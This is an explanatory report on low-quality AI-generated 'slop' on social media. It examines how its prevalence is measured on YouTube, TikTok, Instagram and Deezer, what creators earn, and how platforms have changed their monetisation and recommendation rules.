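# Low-quality AI-generated content on social media: how many users it reaches and what it does to them

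## What low-quality AI-generated content is and how its reach and harm can be measured

AI slop is low-quality content that people make in bulk with generative AI, software that turns a short written instruction into text, images, sound or video. Its makers mostly want views, followers or advertising money. The label caught on after ChatGPT and the first open image generators reached the public in 2022, and Merriam-Webster's *2025 Word of the Year* (2025) was "slop". People disagree about how much of it users see and whether it harms them.

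The best-known early example of slop is "Shrimp Jesus", a series of images combining Jesus with shrimp that spread widely on Facebook in 2024. *AI Slop and the Information Ecosystem* (Weedon, François and Ponak, 2026), the proceedings of a Columbia University workshop, reports that spam networks made many of these posts to gather an audience, which they later steered to scam sites and pages full of ads. Another example, a one-minute drama in which a ginger cat saves up for a ring but loses his partner to a rich white cat, had 186.5 million views when Li and Banks (2026) described it in *Defective, Amplified, Contested*. Slop can also look respectable. Some YouTube channels produce narrated history videos more than three hours long, and one about how medieval peasants got through cold nights had 2.3 million views before a journalist noticed its AI narrator breaking off mid-sentence into a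 drawn-out noise.

Viewers of such things need not follow the people who make them. Social media companies now fill much of the screen with a recommendation feed, a stream of posts that an algorithm picks for each user. In 2021, 57% of the posts people saw on Facebook came from family and friends, according to Meta's *Introducing the Widely Viewed Content Report* (2021). By the second quarter of 2026, Meta's *Widely Viewed Content Report* (2026) put friends at 20.2% of views in the US Feed, and posts from sources the viewer had no connection to at 36.6%. (The comparison is rough, because Meta now files a post that fits several categories under "recommended" first.)

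TikTok's For You page relies even less on whom a user follows. TikTok scores each candidate video by how likely it estimates the user is to interact with it, then shows the videos with the highest scores. According to TikTok (2023), finishing a longer video is a strong sign of interest, while an account's follower count is not a direct factor. A new channel can therefore reach a large audience if enough people keep watching, which suits anyone who can produce many videos a day and wait for one to become popular.

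### What counts as slop

Merriam-Webster defines slop as "digital content of low quality" made with AI, usually in quantity. The Cambridge Dictionary, which added a definition in June 2025, defines it as content of very low quality, "especially" when AI created it, so a shoddy human-made video could also qualify.

The video-editing company Kapwing, whose counts journalists often cite, includes motive in its definition. Its *AI Slop Report* defines slop as careless, low-quality, automatically generated content distributed "to farm views and subscriptions or sway political opinion". This includes political propaganda but excludes a hobbyist who posts one ugly picture for fun. The definition is hard to apply because viewers cannot see why someone posted a video. Participants in the Columbia workshop placed slop between harmless creative work and deliberate abuse. They judged that election misinformation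 and coordinated influence operations were arguably not slop, because their purpose is to cause harm. Indicator's *A tentative taxonomy of AI slop* includes political material but observes that most slop is not misinformation, as it typically doesn't present itself as genuine. The answer to whether slop manipulates voters therefore depends on which of these definitions is used.

Ordinary users define low-quality AI content in yet another way. Li and Banks collected 516 posts and comments from six Reddit forums, all written between January 2023 and October 2025 and containing the phrase "AI slop". One researcher read them all and grouped the ideas in them into themes, and the other checked the grouping. A post could fall under several themes.

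- Defects in the content itself came up in 305 items. Visual faults such as fused bodies and misspelled signs led (108), but cruelty and other moral offences were close behind (92), ahead of incoherent plots (63) and falsehoods (39). In 35 items the objection was simply that a machine had made the thing.
- Complaints about platforms came up in 110: feeds full of repeats, controls that seemed to do nothing, and likes that looked as if they came from bots.
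- Resistance came up in 103, from blaming creators and executives to blocking, reporting and quitting.
- Entertainment came up in 80, and in 68 of those the writer enjoyed the material.

From this the researchers define AI slop as "audience-contested AI-generated content characterized by constitutional defects and enabled by platform logics". This means content that AI made, that has something wrong with it, that spreads because of the platform's incentives, and that viewers disagree about. The counts don't represent users in general, because people who write "AI slop" on a forum have already adopted an insulting term, and some of the forums exist to mock such content. The 68 items expressing enjoyment are therefore more notable than they would be in a general sample.

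Even trained judges disagree about whether a text is slop. For *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025) hired professional copy-editors to mark up news articles and answers to search questions. Three of them judged a shared set of texts, first deciding whether each was slop and then highlighting the faulty passages. Their agreement on whether a text was slop, measured by Cohen's kappa, ranged from −0.12 to 0.11, where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect agreement. A second statistic, less sensitive to how rare a label is, gave 0.07 to 0.21, which is still poor. They agreed much more on which passages were bad, with 64% to 80% of the text one editor highlighted overlapping with another's. So people can see the same faults in a text and still disagree about whether it is slop. The researchers also note that human writing can read as slop and that much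 AI writing does not.

"Brainrot" is repetitive, nonsensical video that holds attention, and people make it with or without AI. Kapwing defines it partly by its effect, which is to corrode the viewer's mental state during watching. A count of brainrot under this definition therefore assumes that watching it is harmful.

In a sample of 500 short videos shown to a new YouTube account, Kapwing counted 104 as AI-generated and 165 as brainrot, but it didn't publish how many were both. The share of "slop or brainrot" in that feed could therefore be anywhere from 33%, if every AI-generated video was also brainrot, to 54%, if none was. The share of low-quality AI-generated video could be well under 21%, since some of the 104 may have been good. Most researchers instead count AI-generated content of any quality, which software can estimate. That figure is easier to reproduce, but it is an upper limit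 on slop only if the software misses no AI-generated content.

### Flood or nuisance

People who have studied AI-generated content closely disagree about its effects. Some think it is filling feeds and leaving users worse off. 404 Media's *LinkedIn and X Are Flooded With AI Spam, Browsing Data Suggests* concludes that people are "regularly wading through AI dreck on hugely popular sites", and Max Spero, who runs the AI-detection company Pangram, calls AI content "a tax on readers' time". On this view, users can be harmed even if no single video does any damage. Weedon and colleagues describe harms that build up slowly: people spend longer checking what they read, moderators and journalists get more work, search gets worse, and trust declines. Repetition may also matter, because people tend to believe a claim more readily the more often they see it. Renée DiResta, who studies online manipulation,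 argued at the workshop that a mass of cartoonish fakes also gives cover to serious ones, because their makers can say they were only posting a meme.

A less alarmed view is that most people see little slop or aren't bothered by it. Scientific American's *The Slop Cycle* places it in a centuries-long pattern in which new tools produce a flood of poor work, audiences adapt, and some of the next era's art comes out of the excess. Many viewers enjoy AI-generated content such as videos of talking cats. Weedon and colleagues list harms from slop but call the evidence for a general decline uneven. They also cite research suggesting that people made little use of generative AI for large-scale misinformation on platforms during the 2024 elections.

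The arguments on both sides have weaknesses. People who think low-quality AI content is flooding social media often cite counts of what exists or what a platform offers, which are the easiest numbers to get. Those who consider it a nuisance rely partly on a lack of evidence, which exists in part because platforms hold the data. In August 2024, Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that let outsiders study public posts on Facebook.

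### From upload to harm

A piece of slop has to pass through several stages before it can hurt anyone, and researchers study each stage with different tools.

| Stage | What researchers count | Usual kind of study |
|---|---|---|
| Upload | Items that exist, whether or not anyone sees them | Samples of published pages; platform totals |
| Recommendation | Items a platform offers to an account | Tests with new accounts |
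| Viewing | Items or minutes on a real person's screen | Browsing records that users share; platform logs |
| Belief or mood | Change in a viewer after seeing the item | Experiments; surveys |
| Lasting harm | Lost money, worse health, lower trust or skill over time | Case reports; studies that follow people for months or years |

Supply is the amount of AI-generated content that is uploaded. Pew Research Center's *How much of the internet is written with AI* (2026) measured supply by running almost half a million English-language webpages from a public web archive through an AI detector. This method counts a page that nobody opens as much as the front page of a newspaper. Stat Significant's *How Much of the Internet Is AI Slop* makes this point about a similar chart, which would probably look different if it weighted pages by traffic, because human work still gets an outsized share of reading.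 Supply can also understate how many views AI-generated content gets. The cat drama, for example, is one upload with 186.5 million views.

Tests with new accounts come closer to measuring what users see, but they only capture what a platform recommends. Kapwing reports in *The TikTok AI Slop Report* that 59% of the videos shown to a new account were slop. That figure describes what TikTok offers someone it knows almost nothing about. A person who has used the app for two years gets a different feed, and may scroll past half of it. Even a platform's own view count may not show how many people watched a video. The companion guide to Meta's *Widely Viewed Content Report* states that users do not have to watch a video for Meta to count a view.

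Researchers can learn what people see on social media by asking them to share their records, a method known as data donation. *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* (2026) uses this method and estimates that political content makes up about 18% of users' potential exposure. To study AI-written text, Pangram similarly asked users of its browser extension for permission to collect their results, and analysed roughly a million posts. Participants may not be representative, though, since people who install an AI detector are not a random sample of the public.

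View counts do not measure how content affects viewers. A person can watch an AI-generated cat video to the end, laugh, and believe nothing new. Experiments can isolate an effect by showing AI-generated posts to one randomly chosen group and other posts to another, but they make people look at posts many would have skipped. Their results therefore show how much a post can affect someone who pays attention to it, and estimating the effect on a population also requires exposure data. Surveys are limited because people can report only the slop they recognise.

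Lasting harm is the hardest stage to measure. Weedon and colleagues distinguish first-order harms, which can be traced to a particular item, from second-order harms, which come from the accumulation of many items. One Reddit user in Li and Banks's sample described parents who gave up prescribed treatments after watching AI-generated ads and then fell for several scams. If the account is accurate, it documents a first-order harm, but it doesn't show how common such cases are. For second-order harms, such as damage to trust or to children's thinking, researchers lack a baseline from before the slop arrived and have no good way to separate its effects from those of everything else online.

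### Exposure, reach and the average user

Exposure is what a person is actually shown. As a share, it is

$$\text{exposure share} = \frac{\text{AI-generated items viewed}}{\text{all items viewed}}$$

and the same fraction works with minutes in place of items, which is often better for video, where one person skips after a second and another stays for an hour. Putting only low-quality AI-generated items on top gives the exposure share for slop, with all the trouble over definitions described above.

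Reach is the share of users who see at least one such item in a given period. It is easily confused with exposure, which takes into account how often users see such items, and it sounds more alarming. The Markup's *How We Investigated Facebook's Most Popular Content* (2021) criticised Facebook for ranking its top content by viewers alone, because that measure counts a person once whether they saw something a single time in three months or every day. In the second quarter of 2026, the most widely seen post on Facebook in the US reached 38.9 million accounts, yet the top 20 posts together made up about 0.03% of all views.

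An average can hide just as much. In a hypothetical group of 100 users, 95 view 100 items each, one of which is AI-generated, and the other five view 1,000 items each, 600 of which are AI-generated. Reach is 100%. The typical (median) user has an exposure share of 1%, and the mean of the individual shares is about 4%. But 21% of all 14,500 items viewed are AI-generated, because the five heavy users account for so many of the views. Someone could quote any of these four numbers as "how much AI content people see". The most relevant figure for harm may instead be the five heavy users' 60% exposure share.

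Real feeds can split users in this way. Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, ran automated TikTok accounts that searched for a topic, watched 25 of the results, and then went through 200 videos on the For You page, watching only those on the topic. Cooking reached 44.5% of the feed, compared with 8.5% for an account that skipped everything. Sports betting also reached 44.5%, compared with 1.5%, and fitness reached 38%, compared with 1.5%. The study did not test AI-generated content, which may not behave like a topic because it appears in videos on many different subjects. But if the algorithm does treat it like a topic, a few minutes of watching could give one person a feed with much more of it than another's.

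In the same experiments, the "Not Interested" button worked while accounts kept using it, contrary to the Reddit complaint that the controls do nothing. Among accounts with a history of watching cooking videos, those that kept watching them got 30.5% cooking videos, those that skipped them got 16%, and those that pressed "Not Interested" got 4.75%, about the same as an account with no history. When accounts went back to watching cooking videos, the videos returned in all five runs where the accounts had only skipped them, and in two of five where they had pressed "Not Interested".

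## Totals of uploads, views and app users

News stories about AI slop often quote large totals, such as billions of views or millions of dollars a year. Readers can learn little from these totals about what an ordinary user sees unless they also know how much other content the platform shows. YouTube is the easiest platform to check because it publishes figures for its total views and payments to creators.

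### Popular AI slop channels

In October 2025, Kapwing went through the 100 top trending YouTube channels in every country, as listed by the analytics site Playboard, and picked out the AI slop channels by hand. It then took each channel's views, subscribers and estimated revenue from the statistics site Social Blade and added them up by country. Pakistan had 20 slop channels in its top 100, Egypt 14, South Korea 11 and the US nine. South Korea's slop channels had the most views, with a total of 8.45 billion. Spain's eight had the most subscribers, with 20.2 million.

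A few channels account for much of this. Bandar Apna Dost, an Indian channel about a realistic monkey in human situations, had 2.07 billion views from just over 500 videos, many of them variations on the same set-up. Three Minutes Wisdom, a South Korean channel in which cute pets defeat wild animals, had 2.02 billion views from 140 videos, or about 14 million per video. People upload more than 20 million videos to YouTube every day, according to Tubefilter's *YouTube clarifies that creators can't monetize "generic or repetitive content"* (2026). The two channels drew about four billion views with about 640 videos, a negligible share of uploads.

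The Hungarian article *Büntetni kezdi a YouTube az értéktelen AI-videókat* (Dömös, 2026) reports that Kapwing examined about 15,000 channels and found 278 (1.9%) that posted nothing but AI-generated video. Those 278 channels had more than 63 billion views and 221 million subscribers, and could have been earning about $117 million a year. These totals for all countries combined are the best known from this count, but they come from the Guardian's coverage; Kapwing's own report gives figures only for countries and individual channels.

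These totals are an imperfect measure of slop. They leave out channels too small to trend and channels that mix AI-generated and human-made videos. They may also count too much, because a channel that posts only AI-generated video might be good, and some of a channel's lifetime views may predate its use of AI. The Decoder's *One in five YouTube Shorts shown to new users is AI-generated slop* describes a Pakistani channel, The AI World, that posts AI-generated scenes of catastrophic floods. Before the AI boom, it covered similar themes with real footage, and those videos also drew millions of views.

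An earlier count by the Guardian, based on Playboard data for July 2025, found a higher share. Nearly 10% of YouTube's 100 fastest-growing channels published only AI-generated content, Search Engine Journal reports, including channels about cat soap operas and zombie football stars. A ranking by growth favours new channels, and channels that post only AI-generated video are mostly new, so their share is likely to be higher in this ranking than among popular channels in general.

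Growth figures are also easy to fake. Masters of Prophecy, whose content was all AI-generated, was the fastest-growing channel on YouTube in mid-2025. It went from a few hundred subscribers in February to over 30 million in June. Many of those subscribers may not have been people. Sherwood News' *AI-created videos are quietly taking over YouTube* points out that the channel gained about 100,000 of them in a single day, when it posted no new videos.

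### Slop channels' share of YouTube views

Sixty-three billion views sounds like an enormous number. But Shorts, YouTube's feed of short vertical videos, averages 200 billion views a day, according to YouTube's *From the CEO* (2026), the annual letter of its chief executive, Neal Mohan. Dividing one by the other gives

$$\frac{63 \text{ billion views}}{200 \text{ billion views per day}} = 0.315 \text{ days} \approx 7.6 \text{ hours}$$

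The 278 channels had received 63 billion views in total, which is what Shorts gets in under eight hours. Even if all those views had come within a single year, they would make up only about 0.09% of a year's Shorts views at the current rate. The true share is probably lower, because some of the views may have gone to longer videos, which the Shorts total excludes.

YouTube's view totals also include views from people who scrolled past a video without choosing to watch it. YouTube has counted a Short as viewed from its first frame since March 2025, according to PPC Land's *YouTube counts views from the first frame across all formats*, and it extended the rule to all other videos on August 24, 2026. Under the old definition, which YouTube (2026) now calls an "engaged view", a person had to click on the video or keep watching past the first few seconds. Lifetime totals mix the two kinds of view.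 The change affects both the 200 billion and the 63 billion, so it may not alter their ratio much.

The other totals for slop channels also look small beside those for YouTube as a whole. YouTube says in its letter that it paid creators, artists and media companies over $100 billion in four years, an average of more than $25 billion a year. Miami Herald's *Google's CEO just dropped a wild new YouTube number* reports that 10 million channels were publishing Shorts daily as of March 2026.

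| Total | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 278 AI-only channels | About 15,000 top trending channels | 1.9% |
| 278 AI-only channels | 10 million channels publishing Shorts daily | 0.003% |
| 63 billion lifetime views | 200 billion Shorts views a day | 7.6 hours of viewing |
| $117 million in estimated yearly earnings | More than $25 billion in average yearly payments | Under 0.5% |

The count covers only the most successful channels, so it doesn't prove that AI-generated video is rare on YouTube. When Kapwing opened a new account, 21% of the Shorts it was shown were AI-generated. If everyone's feed looked like that, AI-generated Shorts would get 42 billion views a day and match the lifetime total of the 278 channels in a day and a half. So either typical feeds contain far less AI-generated video than a new account's, or the great majority of views of AI-generated video go to channels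 outside the count. Both could be true, and channel totals aren't enough to determine how much each matters.

YouTube does not say how many of its daily uploads are AI-generated. The nearest figure in Mohan's letter is the number of channels using YouTube's own AI creation tools, which averaged more than a million a day in December 2025. That would be about a tenth of the number that publish Shorts daily, but it is a poor guide to the amount of slop, because some of these tools only do things like replacing a background, and people can also make AI-generated videos with other companies' software.

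TikTok has labelled at least 1.3 billion videos as made or altered with AI, according to Particle.news' *YouTube Purges Major 'AI Slop' Channels, Erasing About 4.7 Billion Views*. Calculating what share of uploads this represents would require the total number of videos uploaded to TikTok over the same period. The share would still leave out any AI-generated video that neither its creator nor TikTok had labelled.

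### What slop makers earn

Kapwing estimated the slop channels' earnings because it had no access to what YouTube paid them. Social Blade multiplies a channel's views over a year by a range of possible advertising rates, and Kapwing used the midpoint of the results. By this method, Bandar Apna Dost could be earning $4.25 million a year, and the ten highest-earning slop channels a combined $33.6 million, as The Decoder reports. Kapwing cautions that these estimates assume the channels are collecting advertising money at all.

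One creator's account suggests that these estimates are too high. Mark Lawrence I Garilao, a 21-year-old computer science student in the Philippines, makes videos about an animated kitten and its muscular father. In 2025 he told NPR, the US public radio network, that his best month had brought in $9,000, according to MPR News' *'AI slop' videos may be annoying, but they're racking up views*. His videos had nearly 500 million views in total. Kapwing's estimate for Bandar Apna Dost works out at about $2 per thousand views. At that rate, Garilao's views would have earned him about $1 million, which would take more than nine years at $9,000 a month.

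Garilao is only one creator, and advertising rates vary between countries and kinds of video. But estimates based on public view counts are probably too high, because YouTube pays only for engaged views, while the public count for Shorts includes a view even when someone skips the video at once. The $117 million estimate for all 278 channels may therefore be far above what YouTube paid them.

Slop can still be well worth making, even if a channel doesn't earn millions or succeed most of the time. Garilao's $9,000 was more than he expected to earn in a year in an entry-level job after graduating. He makes one or two clips a day, each taking an hour or two, using ChatGPT for the characters and KlingAI for the video. Max Read, a journalist who has written extensively about slop, told the Guardian that most producers live in middle-income countries where the median wage is lower than what YouTube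 can pay. He named Ukraine, India, Kenya, Nigeria, Brazil and Vietnam.

The payments also affect what people make. Garilao's best month came after he added characters from "Italian brainrot", popular AI-generated figures that include a shark in Nike sneakers. Jason Koebler of 404 Media says makers are trying to win "the algorithmic lottery" with whatever might get people to like, comment and share. Even insulting comments can help. Garilao used to be upset by commenters who called his work slop, but now he gives them a heart and thanks them for their engagement.

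Channels can also earn money from sources other than advertising. The profile of Three Minutes Wisdom carried what appeared to be an affiliate link to Coupang, South Korea's largest online retailer. Such links pay the channel a commission when a viewer buys something, so the channel could make money even if YouTube stopped sharing advertising revenue with it. Garilao, however, says he makes his videos mostly for entertainment.

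Koebler also argues that mass-produced slop is crushing artists and photographers who work without AI by diverting attention from them. The known slop channels' share of views is too small to show this for YouTube as a whole. It could still be true in genres such as animal videos, where human-made clips compete directly with AI-generated ones.

### Removals and payment rules since 2025

YouTube has tried to limit slop mainly by refusing to pay for it. On July 15, 2025, it changed the name of its "repetitious content" rule to "inauthentic content" and specified that the rule covers anything mass-produced. YouTube called this a minor update and said such videos had never been eligible for payment. Casey Fiesler, who studies technology policy at the University of Colorado, told NPR that the update did not explicitly target AI-generated content.

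By early 2026, 11 of the 100 most-subscribed AI slop channels no longer existed and another five had no videos left, according to Kapwing figures in Net Influencer's *YouTube removes major AI slop channels*. These 16 included the two slop channels with the most subscribers, Cuentos Facinantes, which showed low-quality Dragon Ball videos, and Imperio de jesus, which showed Jesus competing in quizzes against Satan and the Grinch. Three Minutes Wisdom still existed but had gone from 140 videos to 20, according to Digital Camera World's *YouTube gets tough on "AI slop"*.

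The 16 removed channels had 4.72 billion views and 35 million subscribers. If all of them were among the 278 AI-only channels, they accounted for about 7% of that group's views and 16% of its subscribers. At the current rate, Shorts gets 4.72 billion views in 34 minutes. Headlines about YouTube "erasing" billions of views can mislead, because people had already watched the videos. The removals reduce exposure only if people see less slop afterwards, which depends on what the recommendation feed shows them instead.

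Other channels seem to have filled at least some of the gap. In late January, Tubefilter's *YouTube has banned some slop channels* (2026) noted that its latest ranking of the world's top 50 channels still included several slop producers. In March, DFRLab's *AI-generated YouTube channels co-opt war coverage to farm nearly two billion views* (2026) described a network of more than two dozen channels that imitated news reports. They used synthetic presenters, automated narration and duplicated material to produce political commentary cheaply, and occasionally included events that never happened. The network had nearly two billion views but fewer than two million subscribers, so most of its views probably came from recommendations or search. Nobody seems to have repeated Kapwing's channel count since the removals, so it isn't known whether the total fell.

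In June 2026, YouTube was testing a survey that asked viewers to rate on a five-point scale whether a video was AI slop. In *YouTube's AI slop purge is punishing the human creators*, Constantin (2026) reports that people who run "faceless" channels, whose makers never appear on camera, complain that YouTube's efforts against slop also penalise their human-made videos. Viewer ratings could make this worse, since even professional editors agree poorly on what counts as slop.

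In July 2026, YouTube divided its inauthentic content rule into three categories that cannot earn money:

- Generic or repetitive videos, such as ones that put the same characters in the same situation over and over with the same outcome.
- "Unsatisfying or off-putting" videos, such as a series of animals in exaggerated distress, or unrelated AI clips stitched together to shock people.
- AI-generated people who pose as human experts on sensitive topics such as health, law, finance or politics.

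TechRepublic's *YouTube Tightens Monetization Rules for AI-Generated and Low-Quality Content* (2026) presents this as making it harder for such channels to earn money. But Tubefilter stresses that YouTube changed only its explanation of the rules, not the rules. Any effect would therefore have to come from creators understanding the rules better or from YouTube enforcing them more strictly. The rules do not ban AI-generated videos, so a channel that loses its payments can stay online and keep getting views.

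A later change to payments may matter more, although YouTube did not present it as a measure against slop. YouTube (2026) announced in August that, from February 1, 2027, a channel will need 10 million qualified views in the previous 90 days to share in revenue from Shorts. This should discourage people who post many videos in the hope of a modest success. But it will also exclude small human creators, and a slop channel with billions of views could easily pass the threshold.

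Mohan's letter shows why YouTube is reluctant to go further. In it, he promises to reduce the spread of low-quality AI content but notes that genres that once seemed odd, such as footage of people playing video games, became mainstream hits. He also promotes YouTube's AI tools, including one that lets creators make Shorts with their own likeness.

*Can the apps stop AI slop?* (Hutchinson, 2026) lists the different approaches other platforms have taken. Pinterest lets users limit the amount of AI-generated content in their feeds, and LinkedIn lets them report AI slop comments. Snapchat has gone further, announcing that it will no longer recommend wholly AI-generated videos in Spotlight, its short-video feed. That should reduce exposure more directly than a payment rule, if Snapchat can identify the videos.

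### Large supply and small audiences

AI-generated content can make up a large share of a platform's uploads but a small share of what people view or play. The clearest example comes from the music streaming service Deezer, which reported in October 2026, in *AI music toggle lets users filter content*, that fully AI-generated tracks make up more than half of its uploads on peak days but only 1% to 3% of its streams. In 2025, up to 85% of streams of these tracks were fraudulent, meaning that someone had played them artificially, typically to collect royalties. If 85% were still fraudulent, real listeners' plays of these tracks would make up less than 0.5% of all streams on Deezer.

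Fast Company Middle East's *Our interest in AI slop is hitting a ceiling* describes the same pattern in an analysis by Peter Woodbridge and John O'Hare, who wrote *Dream Machine*, a book on the creative economy. They estimate that AI-generated content may account for 44% of uploads on some platforms but only 1% to 3% of streams. They call this a "slop ceiling", a limit on how much AI-generated work audiences will consume. But Woodbridge says early signs suggest the platforms are the cause, rather than listeners rejecting the music, because getting discovered is the hard part of any creative business and listeners mostly don't discover AI-generated tracks.

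The figure of 1% to 3% may well not apply to YouTube or TikTok, mainly because Deezer keeps AI-generated tracks out of its recommendations. Deezer's listeners mostly have to look for these tracks, whereas YouTube and TikTok still recommend AI-generated videos, which can reach people who never asked for them. Snapchat's Spotlight may become more like Deezer in what it recommends.

Music also has a much larger back catalogue. New songs, whether AI-generated or human-made, compete with decades of recordings that people already love, so they get a smaller share of streams than of uploads. Short-video feeds probably rely more on recent material, which would give new AI-generated videos a better chance of being watched. Views are also easier to get than streams, because a Short counts as viewed as soon as it starts to play.

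For text, only the amount published is known. The marketing agency Graphite analyzed 55,400 pages and found that about half of new English-language web articles have been mainly AI-generated since early 2025, according to Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online*.

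## Tests with new accounts and keyword searches

Researchers can open new accounts to get a closer look at what appears on users' screens, which platform totals don't show. In a new-account test, a researcher signs up, follows nobody and states no interests, then scrolls through the recommendation feed and classifies each video. Academics call such accounts "sock puppets", and *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) describes studies that used them on YouTube and Twitter to examine subjects such as radicalisation and Covid misinformation. Other researchers search for hashtags or keywords and classify the results, which shows what a platform offers on a topic to people who search for it.

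### Kapwing's two new accounts

The most quoted figures on AI slop come from two tests by Kapwing. In October 2025, it ran the YouTube test that found 104 AI-generated videos (21%) and 165 brainrot videos (33%) among 500 Shorts, with neither kind among the first 16. In May 2026, Kapwing did the same on TikTok and counted 294 of the first 500 videos (59%) as slop, including the very first one. (A subheading in its report says "One in Three", which doesn't match its own count.)

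*TikTok Shows 3x More AI Slop Than YouTube, Report Finds* (Southern, 2026) compares the two results, as Kapwing does. But the tests were seven months apart, and Kapwing may not have counted the same things in both. For TikTok, it counted every video with obviously AI-generated visuals, whatever the quality, plus low-quality compilations with clearly AI-generated scripts and voiceovers. Kapwing gives no such rule for the YouTube test. The TikTok figure is therefore closer to a count of recognisable AI-generated content than of slop. It includes any good AI-generated videos and leaves out any realistic enough to fool the person counting.

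After the comparison, The Next Web's *Nearly 60% of TikTok videos shown to new users are AI slop* adds that YouTube has enforced its rules more aggressively, citing YouTube's removal of 16 channels in January 2026. Those removals can't explain YouTube's lower figure, because Kapwing ran its YouTube test three months earlier.

Kapwing sells video-editing tools, including AI ones, and these reports bring it publicity. This could bias its counts in either direction, since alarming numbers attract readers but also hurt AI video's reputation. Kapwing also doesn't report having a second person check its classifications, which is a more concrete weakness.

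Kapwing also compared 20 popular categories on TikTok. It took at least three of the most popular hashtags for each category and classified the 10,742 videos featured on those hashtags' pages. Slop made up 1.3% of the videos in fashion, 1.5% in music and 1.6% in fitness, but about a third in history (33.5%), health (33.8%) and science and education (35.0%). Children's videos had the highest rate, at 57.4%. In nine of the 20 categories, more than 10% of the videos were slop. The rates probably vary because AI is better suited to videos that can consist of narration over illustrations than to those where viewers want to see real clothes or a real person exercising.

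The new account's rate of 59% was higher than the rate in any of these categories. Even allowing for chance, a feed that drew only on these 20 topics would have had to consist almost entirely of children's videos to reach 59%. So the For You page must have chosen videos quite differently from the hashtag pages, or drawn heavily on subjects outside the 20 categories. Someone who mostly watches fashion videos, by contrast, may see hardly any slop.

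### Sampling error and differences between accounts

Five hundred videos is a reasonably large sample of one feed. If each video is an independent draw, the 95% margin of error is

$$1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

where *p* is the share of AI-generated videos and *n* is the number of videos. This gives 3.6 percentage points either way for YouTube and 4.3 for TikTok, so the ranges are about 17% to 24% and 54% to 63%. Chance in the choice of videos can't account for the gap between the two accounts.

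But this margin only covers how much the result might change if the same account, in the same state, drew another 500 videos. It doesn't cover a second account, which might be in another country, start on another day or belong to someone who scrolls differently. Kapwing tested one account per platform, so its results can't show how much accounts differ.

Suppose, for illustration, that the true share of slop varies between new accounts with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. A test with one account would then have a margin of error of about 30 points. Scrolling through 5,000 videos instead of 500 would barely reduce that margin. Viewing 25 videos on each of 20 accounts, for the same total of 500, would cut it to about 7 points.

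Larger tests are feasible. *Catching Dark Signals in Algorithms* (2025), which studied unsafe videos recommended to children and teenagers, used data from 396 test profiles on YouTube, Instagram and TikTok, covering 12 experimental conditions. It collected 7,920 different items at three points in April and May 2023, an average of 20 per profile. Twenty items are too few to describe any one feed well, but the full set can show how much feeds differ. Nobody seems to have published a test of this size for AI slop.

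The formula also assumes that a feed stays the same throughout the test, but Kapwing's YouTube feed probably changed. At least 33% of the 500 Shorts were AI-generated or brainrot, yet none of the first 16 were. If each Short had a 33% chance of being either, that would happen in only about one in 600 tests. YouTube may show new accounts a safer selection at first, or it may have adjusted the feed in response to how the tester watched.

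The second possibility is a problem for any test that relies on a person. Someone has to watch part of a video to judge whether AI made it, and the platform may take that as a sign of interest. In their audit of TikTok's feed controls, Kaplan and colleagues used automated accounts that skipped unwanted videos within 0.2 to 2 seconds. They also found a way to request the next 200 videos TikTok had queued for an account without sending any signal about watching them. Kapwing doesn't report how long its tester spent on each video. If the tester lingered over suspicious ones, the test itself could have raised the share of slop.

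### What platforms recommend to a stranger

Recommendation systems rely on a user's past behaviour, so they have little information about someone who has just joined. Computer scientists call this the cold-start problem. TikTok says, in a description that Kapwing quotes, that it shows new users "popular content appropriate for a broad audience", along with content that suits their location and language, until it learns what they like.

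A new account's feed is therefore a poor guide to the platform as a whole, although *1 in 5 YouTube Shorts is AI slop now* suggests that, in theory, an account without personalised recommendations should give "a good overview of YouTube content at large". An algorithm still chooses the videos, so the feed is neither a random sample of uploads, most of which few people ever watch, nor an average of existing users' feeds, which are personalised to interests such as football or woodworking.

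The new-account figure seems more likely to be too high than too low for most users. Slop often features animals, babies and disasters, which can hold people's attention whatever their interests or language. Such videos are a sensible choice when a platform has no data on the viewer, but less so once its data show that the viewer likes woodworking. A person who enjoys AI-generated videos and watches them to the end, however, could easily get more of them than a new account does.

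Headlines often omit that these findings apply to new users. The News International's headline is *60% of TikTok's feed is now AI slop, report finds* (2026), and the limit to new users appears only in the article's text. In *Going down the tubes* (Down, 2025), the Guardian headline refers to an algorithm that "force-feeds YouTube users", and the first sentence specifies new users.

Some outlets also added Kapwing's two YouTube percentages together. WeRSM's *1 in 5 YouTube Shorts Is Now AI Slop* and Samaa TV's *What's really taking over YouTube Shorts* both conclude that slop and brainrot make up more than half of what new users see. General (2026), in *Over 20% of videos shown to new YouTube users are AI slop*, calls the brainrot "another 33%". Adding the percentages is correct only if no video was both slop and brainrot, which is very unlikely because Kapwing says brainrot is often made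 with AI.

PPC Land makes a different mistake in its headline, *One third of YouTube Shorts feed now consists of AI generated slop*, which counts all the brainrot as AI-generated. Kapwing found 165 brainrot videos but only 104 AI-generated ones, so at least 61 of the brainrot videos were made without AI, as far as Kapwing could tell.

### Searches for hashtags and keywords

Search audits avoid some of these problems because the researcher chooses the search terms. *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues, 2025), a report by the research group AI Forensics, uses searches instead of feeds because what a feed shows depends heavily on whether the user has engaged with AI-generated content before.

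In June 2025, researchers created accounts that appeared to be in Spain, Germany and Poland, and searched TikTok and Instagram for 13 hashtags: #trump, #zelensky, #pope, #health and #history, plus translations. None of the hashtags mentions AI, so the results show how often people get AI-generated content without asking for it. Two people independently judged whether each of the top 30 results for each search was AI-generated, without seeing captions or AI labels. After a practice round, they disagreed on about 4% of items.

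On TikTok, 344 of 1,410 results (24%) contained AI-generated images or video. In 101 of these, the AI-generated visuals were mixed with other material, so results with wholly AI-generated visuals made up about 17% of the total. On Instagram, the counts by country add up to 19 of 690 results, or just under 3%, although the figure in the report's text is 4.9%. The researchers suspect they would have found more if they had looked only at Reels, Instagram's short videos, because Instagram's search also includes still photographs and other posts.

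On TikTok, the share of AI-generated content varied widely by hashtag. It was under 3% for #health in Poland on one date, 40% for #history in Germany, and over 53% for one pope-related hashtag in Poland. The Spanish equivalent, #papa, returned no AI-generated content, probably because the word also means "dad" and many results were about fatherhood.

Of 140 different AI-generated videos on TikTok, 121 came from accounts whose ten latest posts were all AI-generated. Stanusch and colleagues call these "Agentic AI Accounts" and believe they are at least partly automated. The count doesn't prove this, because someone could also post only AI-generated content by hand.

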